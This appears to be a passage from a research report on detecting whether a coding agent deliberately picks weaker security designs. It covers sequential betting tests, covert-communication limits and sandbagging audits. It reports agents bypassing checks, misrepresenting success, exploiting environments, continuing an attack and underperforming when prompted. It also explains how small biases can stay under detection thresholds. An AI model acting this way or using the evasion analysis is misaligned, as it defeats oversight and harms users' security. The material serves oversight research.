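In the simplest anytime-valid test, the overseer starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each decision, bets that the agent is biased. After each choice, the overseer multiplies the money by that choice's likelihood ratio. In the running example (an honest rate of 40% and a biased rate of 55%), the ratio is 1.375 for a weaker choice and 0.75 for a stronger one. The overseer raises an alarm when the total reaches 1 divided by the permitted false positive rate, which is 100 for a rate of 1%.

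If the agent is honest, the bet is fair:

$$0.40\times1.375+0.60\times0.75=1.$$

The overseer therefore can't expect to make money from an honest agent, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Suppose an honest agent had a 2% chance of ever pushing the total to 100. An overseer who planned to stop at that point would turn one unit into at least 0.02 × 100 = 2 units on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The same argument rules out any chance above 1%, a result statisticians call Ville's inequality. They call the payoff of such a bet an e-value, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of the field, describes likelihood ratios as the most important example.

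If the agent is biased, the money tends to grow. On the natural-log scale, the average growth per decision is

$$0.55\ln1.375+0.45\ln0.75\approx0.046.$$

The natural log of 100 is about 4.6, so the alarm comes after roughly 100 decisions on average. With 55 weaker choices in the first 100 decisions, the overseer has 96 units, and one more weaker choice brings the total to 132, past the alarm threshold of 100. Against an honest agent, the average growth is about −0.045, so the overseer's money shrinks toward zero.

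The fixed test for the same bias needed 141 decisions to reach 90% power. The betting test would flag about half of such biased agents within 90 decisions, but would need about 190 to flag 90% of them. Most alarms would therefore come sooner than with the fixed test, and the rest would come later. Weak effects are also harder to establish with anytime-valid methods. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while the anytime-valid intervals did so for 20.

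The bets have to be fair for every decision. If honest agents choose the weaker password hash 20% of the time, a bet on a 15-point excess should multiply the money by 1.75 when the agent chooses the weaker hash and by 0.8125 when it doesn't. If decisions within a project are linked so that one weaker choice makes another more likely, the original odds favour the overseer after the first weaker choice and produce false alarms. The simplest solution is to place one bet per project.

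### When the size or start of the bias is unknown

A bet on the wrong amount of bias can lose money even when the agent is biased. If the agent's true rate is 45%, money bet on a rate of 55% tends to shrink, and it grows 100-fold, enough to trigger the alarm, only about one time in five, however long the overseer waits. The overseer can instead bet half the money on 45% and half on 55%. Each half then has to grow 200-fold to trigger the alarm by itself, which delays detection of a 55% agent by about 15 decisions, but a 45% agent would typically set off the alarm after about 1,000 decisions.

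Johari and colleagues spread the money over a continuous range of possible effects. Given enough data, their test detects any real difference, however small. In their simulations, choosing a range ten times too wide or too narrow made tests only slightly longer. A commercial A/B testing service began using the method in January 2015.

The bias may also start late, perhaps because somebody changes the agent's instructions. After 300 honest decisions, the overseer would typically have about one 800,000th of a unit left. If the agent then became biased, the account would take about 400 decisions to reach 100 units, instead of about 100 decisions. To avoid this, the overseer can open a new account with one unit at every decision and add up all the accounts. Because this adds money at every decision, an alarm threshold of 100 units now guarantees only that false alarms will come at least 100 decisions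 apart on average. Raising the threshold to 10,000 units increases that minimum average to 10,000 decisions, and detecting the change then takes up to about 200 decisions.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to an AI system that drafts doctors' notes. They used notes from 60 days before and after a known model update in a rheumatology department. Monitors that kept adjusting their measure of what had changed detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The researchers estimated normal behaviour from only 30 earlier observations, which was enough to control false alarms in their experiments. For coding decisions, a baseline rate estimated from 30 observations would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, too large to detect a 15-point bias reliably.

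An overseer can use the results so far to decide where to look next, because each bet is placed before its outcome is known. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, using a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. An overseer could similarly shift the tests towards a customer or type of decision where an excess seems to be appearing, though the result would then be evidence about those cases rather than the agent's average rate.

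### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, used betting to find out whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version. The test repeats four steps:

1. Both versions answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for instance for how toxic it is.
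3. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, sets the bet. If the old version scored $b$ and the new one $b'$, the auditor multiplies the money by $(1+\phi(b)-\phi(b'))/e^{\epsilon}$, where $\phi$ is the network's output.
4. If the total has reached 1 divided by the permitted false positive rate, the auditor raises an alarm. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

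The tolerance parameter, $\epsilon$, sets how large a change the auditor will ignore. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ slightly reduces the return on every bet, so the money can keep growing only if the two versions differ by more than the tolerance. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the test checks for any change.

Richter and colleagues first removed the safety training from three small models released in late 2023 and 2024 (versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), saving each model at ten stages of the process. With the tolerance set to zero and a 5% false positive rate, the test detected even the least altered stages almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

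They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks and set the tolerance to the difference caused by changing only the sampling settings. The test detected all five altered models. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. In the translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference between simple prompts and prompts with worked examples. The test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a better translator, in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

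Richter and colleagues did not try the test on design choices, which would require a scorer that can identify the weaker option. They also warn that the test isn't designed to find rare, isolated changes such as backdoors. If a weaker choice scored 1 and a stronger one 0, the two versions' scores would cancel out whenever both made the same kind of choice, so the test would miss a bias already present in the old version.

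Later researchers have looked for models that change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services from ten providers hourly for more than four months, using the probabilities each model assigned to a single word or word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two providers declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes further training, compression and a new system prompt among the possible causes. Any of these would be a reason to measure the baseline again.

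Even a dated version of a model may change over time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of one GPT-4.1 version after a year. Nine comparisons together suggested a change (p = 0.005), but none was significant on its own after correction. The original responses also contained no record of which model had produced them. *SLICE* (2026) estimates what share of requests a provider sends to a different model, with an interval that stays valid even if it is checked continuously. It relies on each model's distinctive way of answering requests for something random. Its experiment used real replies but simulated the switching.

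*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closest to monitoring an agent's security choices. In one of its experiments, the instructions required the agent's code to recheck that a user was still logged in. At each step, a program searched the code for that check and recorded a violation if it was missing. A betting test could use this kind of yes-or-no record. But leaving out a required check breaks an explicit rule, so the experiment doesn't measure bias among defensible designs.

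### A bound on undetected bias

After years of monitoring without an alarm, an overseer will want to know how much bias could have gone unnoticed. With a known baseline rate of 40% and independent decisions, the standard deviation of an honest agent's count is

$$\sqrt{n\times0.4\times0.6}\approx0.49\sqrt{n}.$$

An excess of one standard deviation is hard to tell from chance. A single test with a 1% false positive rate would detect it only about 9% of the time. But while the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this amount grows only tenfold:

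| Decisions | Weaker choices expected from an honest agent | Excess of one standard deviation | The same excess as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4.9 | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 49 | 0.49 points |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 490 | 0.049 points |

An overseer who wants a firmer bound can ask how large an excess the test would have detected 90% of the time. That is about $1.77\sqrt{n}$, or 177 excess weaker choices in 10,000 and 1,770 in a million. The bound for an anytime-valid test is larger and grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, because the overseer can check the results at any time. In every case, the excess rate that could go undetected shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so a persistent bias of any fixed size will eventually be detected.

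### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers found the same limit when they studied hidden radio messages. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the standard example, in which Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie measures the total power he receives over $n$ time slots. Background noise makes this total vary by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and if Alice adds much more power than that, Willie will detect her. The length of the message she can hide therefore grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so with four times as many slots she can send only twice as much.

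Honest agents vary in how many weaker choices they make, and for an overseer this variation corresponds to the noise. The suspect's extra weaker choices correspond to Alice's signal. The comparison applies only to detection, since a saboteur doesn't need anybody to decode a message.

The law assumes that Willie knows how strong the noise is and when Alice would transmit. His reception also has to be noisy, or he would notice any transmission. In the original version, Alice and Bob share a secret in advance. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) showed that Alice and Bob don't need the secret if Willie's reception is noisier than Bob's. The paper studied a channel that carries only zeros and ones and sometimes flips them, which resembles a record of weaker and stronger choices.

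Alice can send more in several cases. If Willie doesn't know when she might transmit, he has to search a longer period, and she can hide a longer message. If he allows her to send ordinary messages, she can hide an amount proportional to $n$ among them. Che and colleagues found that she can also hide an amount proportional to $n$ when Willie knows only that the rate of flipped digits lies within some range.

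*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) explains that Willie can sometimes overcome this ignorance by measuring the noise during quiet periods, which restores the square-root limit. But if another transmitter keeps changing the noise at random, he can't use those measurements to predict the noise during a possible transmission. The hidden message can then grow in proportion to $n$ again, even if Willie uses the best possible detector.

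### Where the bound gives little protection

The square-root bound limits the number of extra weaker choices, but not the damage they do. Suppose ten of 10,000 decisions protect administrators' accounts. An honest agent would take the weaker option in about four of them. If the suspect takes it in all ten, its total number of weaker choices rises by six, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Weighting decisions by severity helps. Testing the ten decisions separately also helps, because an honest agent would choose the weaker option in all of them only about once in 9,500 times.

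Even a separate test can't help when there are very few critical decisions. An honest agent that makes five such decisions has a slightly more than 1% chance of taking the weaker option every time, so a test with a 1% false positive rate can never flag an agent that has made five or fewer. When decisions are this important and rare, a company would do better to require the strongest option and have someone check it.

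An uncertain baseline can weaken the bound much more. Suppose the overseer knows only that the honest rate is between 38% and 42%. If the test assumes 40% but an honest agent's rate is 42%, even a small bet on 42% will eventually lead the overseer to accuse that agent, typically after about 5,600 decisions. To prevent this, the overseer can raise an alarm only on evidence of a rate above 42%. But if an honest agent's rate on these decisions is 38%, the test will probably never flag a suspect at 42%, who makes 400 extra weaker choices in 10,000 decisions and 40,000 in a million. When the baseline is known, one standard deviation over a million decisions is about 490 choices.

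Running comparison agents throughout the monitoring period gives the overseer a baseline, as quiet periods do for Willie. With one comparison decision for each of the suspect's, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is about $0.69\sqrt{n}$, so the square-root bound applies again with a somewhat larger constant. This works only if the comparison agents choose the weaker option as often as an honest version of the suspect would. If their rate differs from the honest rate by one percentage point, the gap is 10,000 choices in a million, and the overseer can't distinguish it from a one-point bias using the counts alone.

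## Separating sabotage from habit, error and outside influence

If the suspect's 15-point excess holds up on fresh decisions from many projects, the overseer can rule out luck. But the tests can't rule out an innocent cause, because an agent that learned to program from old tutorials could produce the same counts.

### Seven possible causes

An agent that chooses weaker designs may intend harm, or it may not know enough about security. It may repeat designs that were common in its training data, or prefer designs that need less code and fewer services. It may copy weaknesses from the project it is working on, or follow instructions that an outsider hid in a file or web page. Its training may also have rewarded something that happens to correlate with weaker designs.

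*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, judges an AI system's intent by what the system knew. It calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Some design choices fit neither definition well. For example, an agent may know that Argon2 is stronger than PBKDF2 and still believe the company would be happy with either.

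Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Where the excess should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ability | Decisions where the agent can't name the stronger option when asked | A short explanation of the options |
| Habit from training data | Decisions where the weaker option is the older or more common one | An instruction to follow current guidance |
| Preference for simple or cheap designs | Decisions where the stronger option takes more code, money or services | Making the stronger option equally easy |
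| Weak surrounding code | Projects that already contain similar weaknesses | A clean copy of the project |
| Planted instructions | Tasks where the agent reads a particular file, package or page | Removing the planted text |
| Side effect of training | All work since a particular model version | Returning to the earlier version |
| Intent | Decisions where a weakness would be most useful to somebody | No single change to the task |

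The causes can overlap. CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek wrote insecure code as a side effect of its political training. Such a side effect could look like intent because it singles out certain customers. Planted instructions do involve intent, but the intent is that of the outsider who wrote them.

OpenAI found a side effect of this general kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting cybersecurity evaluations. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some agents received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour even though nobody intended to teach it.

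An overseer can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. Suppose the overseer suspects that an agent chooses weaker options because it prefers simple designs. They could collect 100 new decisions where the stronger option takes no extra effort, for example because one library offers both hashing functions through the same call. If honest agents still choose the weaker option 40% of the time, an agent that only avoids effort should choose it at about the same rate. If the suspected agent still chooses it about 55 times, effort is a poor explanation. Habit is still possible, because the weaker function may be more common in the training data. To test that, the overseer would need decisions where the stronger option is more common.

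### A model that didn't want to fix the errors

Researchers have used this approach on a coding agent. They gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a small job in a software library and told it to commit the result. A type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

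The researchers then tested what each explanation predicted. If the model was avoiding work, it should have taken the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly with the number of errors. If it mistakenly believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

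Finally, the researchers looked for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, reasoning that a model with something to hide would ask for a narrower review. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have recognised the test or not understood it.

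*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind this case, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. One experiment is rarely enough, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 5% of real excesses come from intent, and an experiment gives a result that is four times as likely under intent as under the innocent causes. That result raises the probability of intent from 5% to about 17%. Three such independent results would together raise it to about 77%.

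The initial estimate of how likely sabotage is should probably be low. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, DeepSeek R1 did badly on mathematics problems after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. The model had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform, but a count of its wrong answers would have looked just like sandbagging.

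But these were cases that somebody noticed and investigated. The same essay warns that a competent misaligned model would probably act where it could plausibly deny wrongdoing, so a list of solved cases may make innocent explanations look more common than they are.

### The argument from knowledge

Some people would infer intent from the pattern alone, without running the experiments. They argue that an agent must be able to recognise the better option to avoid it consistently, so a strong enough preference for the weaker option shows that the agent knows which is better and is avoiding it.

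Clinical psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the psychologist might show someone 50 pictures, then 50 pairs, each with one of those pictures and a new one, and ask which picture in each pair they have seen before. Someone who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. A guesser gets 15 or fewer only about once in 300 tests, so a person with that score probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately picked the wrong ones.

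*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a score below chance on a two-option test as a near-certain sign of deliberate wrong answers. But most people who fake a problem don't score that low, so a normal score is only weak evidence of honesty, and psychologists combine several tests.

Cacioli tried the method on three small language models, each with fewer than nine billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama-3-8B on law.

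Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama did get worse, but by favouring certain positions in the list. It answered E in 31.8% of cases and F in 26.1%, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points under this instruction.

Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was clearer. When asked to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi 3.0%. Both could therefore identify right answers, but they didn't use that knowledge when asked to underperform.

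Because Cacioli had kept the options in their original order, the preference for E and F might have reflected something about the wrong answers in those positions. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), he rotated the options. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3% of the time when it was at A.

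The evidence on individual questions was weaker. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for a fixed rule. Cacioli doesn't know how often an honest model would show a similar preference under pressure, so the pattern isn't ready to be used as a detector. The models are small and old by current standards, and a larger one might respond to the same instruction by avoiding right answers.

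Still, Llama was underperforming because it had been told to, and a test for deliberate avoidance missed this. Similarly, if a model followed a crude rule for writing worse code, the result could look the same as an innocent habit.

#### Design choices have no chance rate

The clinical test works because everyone can agree on what a person who remembers nothing would score, but design choices have no agreed chance rate. OWASP's advice on password hashing covers four methods, so an agent choosing a method at random would use Argon2id 25% of the time. But the advice also lists five settings for Argon2id, and an agent choosing at random among those five settings and the other three methods would use Argon2id 62.5% of the time. A suspect agent that uses Argon2id for 45% of its services is above the first chance rate and below the second.

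An ignorant agent would use whatever it had seen most often rather than choose at random, so it might pick the weaker option nearly every time. The models that Twist and colleagues tested never used Rust for projects where speed mattered. That is less often than random choice would produce, but it is no sign that they were trying to make the projects slow.

In the clinical test, someone with no knowledge scores around chance by guessing, so a score below chance has to come from knowledge. The honest baseline doesn't support the same inference. Honest coding agents usually know something about security and still choose the weaker option 40% of the time, so an agent could exceed that rate because it knows less than they do.

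An overseer could run a forced-choice test by showing the agent two finished designs in random order and asking which one to use. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would pick the less secure one about half the time. If the agent picked it in 140 of 200 pairs, 5.7 standard deviations above the 100 expected from guessing, it could clearly tell the designs apart. But if the less secure design were usually shorter, the agent might be choosing by length. The overseer would have to balance the pairs for length, age and popularity before concluding that the agent was reacting to security.

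Even when an agent knows the better option, choosing a worse one doesn't prove that it intended sabotage. The agent may just not have thought about security while writing. Models that copied a vulnerability from the surrounding code could often identify it when asked afterwards.

### Tests and audits for sandbagging

Sandbagging research has a similar problem, because a model that hides its ability and a model that lacks it can both get low scores. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses a likelihood ratio to try to tell them apart. It models an agent that wants to do dangerous things and faces 50 tests of dangerous ability. If the agent's total score crosses a safety threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for some time. A rational agent therefore deliberately scores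 lower than it could.

For any sequence of scores, the test calculates

$$\frac{P(\text{scores}\mid\text{the agent is incompetent})}{P(\text{scores}\mid\text{the agent is sandbagging})}.$$

A high ratio points to incompetence and a low one to sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind. With a lenient threshold, the test separated them almost perfectly, because the threshold allowed the sandbagging agent some high scores that an incompetent agent would hardly ever get. With the strictest threshold, which allowed at most one extremely dangerous answer, the test became almost useless once the agent expected 100 steps of freedom after release. The agent then had to behave so much like an incompetent one that its scores gave little evidence either way.

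The calculation also requires a model of honest incompetence. Dyer and colleagues assumed an agent that always takes the least dangerous action available. For design choices, an overseer would need to model how an honest but biased agent chooses and how a saboteur chooses. If both agents' choices followed the same pattern, the ratio would be 1 no matter how many choices the overseer collected.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could find sandbagging models. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though they could have odd habits that didn't affect their scores. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and measuring the models' internal states.

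The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models, largely because the harmless habits looked suspicious. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

The most useful method was training. When the sandbagging models were trained on a single correct demonstration of a task, they recovered their full performance on that task. But this sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training is therefore more useful for getting good work from a model than for finding out whether it was deceptive.

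Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues expect that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks, which would include most software design.

Anthropic's audit caught all three overt saboteurs, but Treutlein and colleagues report that only the most flagrant one was evident from the automated auditing agent's own summary and scores. The human auditor found the other two by reading transcripts with high scores for concerning behaviour. The agent had averaged thousands of transcripts, which hid the evidence, partly because even the benign models misbehaved erratically.

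A few damning transcripts can be stronger evidence of overt sabotage than an average across all transcripts, so an overseer should keep reading individual cases as well as counting them. Treutlein and colleagues leave to future work "subtly suboptimal actions" that aren't strong evidence by themselves, and choices between defensible designs are actions of that kind. When they asked a model to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, it also found some in the benign models' work.

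### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A model's internal states might reveal information that its answers don't. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something, such as whether code is vulnerable, from the numbers a model computes while processing the code. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on five models using pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of kinds absent from the training pairs.

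The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they gave the same answer for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases. The models' internal states therefore contained some information about security that their written answers didn't.

The probes' advantage was modest and mostly not statistically significant against the best alternative, which was to have the model reason step by step and then compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". In early trials on C and C++ flaws, the probes did no better than chance.

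Wiryadi's probes also read the internal states of a model reviewing the code, not of the agent that wrote it. Companies can't inspect the internal states of the most widely used coding agents, because the makers don't release the weights. A developer with access to the weights could train a probe on the suspected agent to see whether it represents PBKDF2 as the weaker option while writing it. That would be harder than distinguishing a vulnerability from its fix. A positive result would also support only the claim that the agent knew PBKDF2 was weaker, which would be equally true of an agent that chose it out of laziness.

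Deception probes are meant to give more direct evidence of motive. Taylor and colleagues' auditors used probes that correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But the probes also flagged benign models with odd habits, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

### Dual EC and the question of intent

Cryptographers spent years on a similar question about people. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which software needs to create secret keys. One of them, Dual EC, was far slower than the others, and cryptographers soon found that its output wasn't quite random. It looked like a poor choice, but a developer could defend it by pointing to the standard. RSA, a security company, made it the default in one of its toolkits.

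In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed that Dual EC might have a much worse problem. The method uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. It keeps a secret number $s$, and at each step it calculates

$$s'=x(sP),\qquad \text{output}=x(s'Q),$$

where $x$ takes a point's first coordinate and the generator drops 16 bits of the output. Suppose somebody knows a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. They can recover the point $s'Q$ from the output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing bits. Multiplying it by $d$ gives

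$$d(s'Q)=s'(dQ)=s'P,$$

and the first coordinate of $s'P$ is the generator's next secret number. From then on they can predict everything it produces.

Nobody can feasibly work out $d$ from the two points, but whoever chose the points could have started from $d$. The standard didn't explain where the points came from. Shumow and Ferguson said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know whether the designer had been aware of the problem.

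This possible secret key makes Dual EC different from a design that is merely weaker, such as DES, an older American encryption standard. In *Standardization for the black hat*, a talk written as mock advice to saboteurs, Bernstein says that IBM wanted DES keys of 128 and then 64 bits, the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted 32 and then 48, and they settled on 56. A short key helps anyone with enough computers, including a foreign government, while Dual EC's weakness would help only someone who knew $d$. Using PBKDF2 in a login service is more like choosing the short key.

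In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on classified NSA memos, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in 2014 it removed the method from its draft revised standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in RSA's toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

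A mathematical analysis showed in 2007 that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a back door, but most of the evidence about intent came from documents that emerged six years later. Nobody has published $d$, the secret value needed to use the back door. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalents to those documents would be its reasoning logs, its messages to other agents and the records of its training. An honest agent with a habit would leave no plan to weaken the code in these records, but a saboteur might not write one down either.

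The same standard offered three faster methods without the unexplained points. Developers who heard the 2007 warning could easily have switched to one of them without waiting for the memos, whether or not they believed NIST had acted in bad faith.

### What deployed agents have done

As of early December 2026, no public incident report appears to show a deployed agent sabotaging its users through defensible design choices, though the reports describe plenty of overt misconduct.

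The June 2026 version of METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases. Some came from METR's own evaluations and most of the rest from companies' public reports. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

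An action enters the catalogue only if it is clearly against the user's intention, so a saboteur that picks PBKDF2 55% of the time would never qualify. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for real incidents, has a similar limit. It instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when uncertain, and marks down any incident where a mundane explanation is at least as plausible as scheming. These rules are sensible for single incidents, but they exclude conduct that is suspicious only when many cases are considered together.

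Agents commit the same kinds of overt misconduct in ordinary coding sessions. Of 8,600 real sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its work, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Agents merged changes without authorisation and claimed approvals they didn't have. Many bypasses apparently came from overeagerness, with agents reasoning that a check was excessive for a small change. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe bypasses, so the rate may not be typical.

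The count of severe cases included only misconduct provable from a transcript without the rest of the codebase. It excluded laziness because neglect is hard to prove. A mild preference for weaker designs would be even harder to prove from one session.

Agents' own explanations also do little to separate sabotage from other causes. After a security incident at AISI in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compared how eleven models behaved in the same situation with what they said about it. Most of the models consistently said the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 continued the attack more consistently than any other model, and was one of the two that most often gave incorrect answers about the situation. The investigation collected 15 kinds of invalid justification from the models' answers.

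Companies can also be slow to notice much more serious conduct. OpenAI started publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, it disclosed two incidents that it rated critical but had discovered only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

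The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If these searches would almost never find biased selection, they would probably find nothing whether or not such saboteurs existed. Detecting it would require counting design choices and comparing the counts with a baseline, which no published incident review seems to have done.

### Whether to act before proving intent

If the overseer finds a real excess but can't prove its cause, the team can require Argon2id in every new service, replace the agent, or keep investigating.

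The case for acting at once is that the code is weaker whatever the reason. Requiring the stronger option works whether the cause is ignorance, habit or malice, at least for that decision. The team can also replace the agent without proving intent, just as a company can drop a supplier whose parts fail too often. If the agent makes 100 such decisions a week, a 15-percentage-point excess adds about 15 weaker choices for every week the team waits. *Castaneda* let a statistical disparity shift the burden of explanation to the State, and an agent under contract has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a person in court.

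Finding the cause first matters because the wrong fix may not work. *Why did my model do that*, another article on investigating models' motives, imagines a coding agent that has put a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent could be scheming or confused, and each possibility needs a different response. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them. This would probably be enough for a confused model, but a model acting on purpose would find a way around it.

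The right response to a suspicious design choice depends on its cause. If the agent means harm, requiring Argon2id settles one decision but leaves the agent to make all the others. If the cause is old code or a planted instruction, a new agent will read the same files and may show the same pattern of choices. False alarms about AI systems also make people less likely to believe a true one.

These are good reasons to keep investigating, but not to postpone the stronger default, which takes little work and is easy to reverse. Replacing the agent requires somewhat more evidence, mainly that another agent does better on the same projects. The comparison with honest agents may already have provided it. Proof of intent matters for more drastic steps, such as treating all the agent's past work as hostile, warning other companies that use the model, or publicly accusing its developer. Even for these,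 the team might reasonably act well short of certainty if the software protects something important enough.

Before changing anything, the team should save the exact model version, the full transcripts and a snapshot of each project, because nobody can rerun the decisions without them. It should then give the replacement agent the same kinds of work and count again. If the new agent shows the same excess in the old repository but not in a clean copy, the cause was probably in the repository, and replacing the first agent did not remove it.
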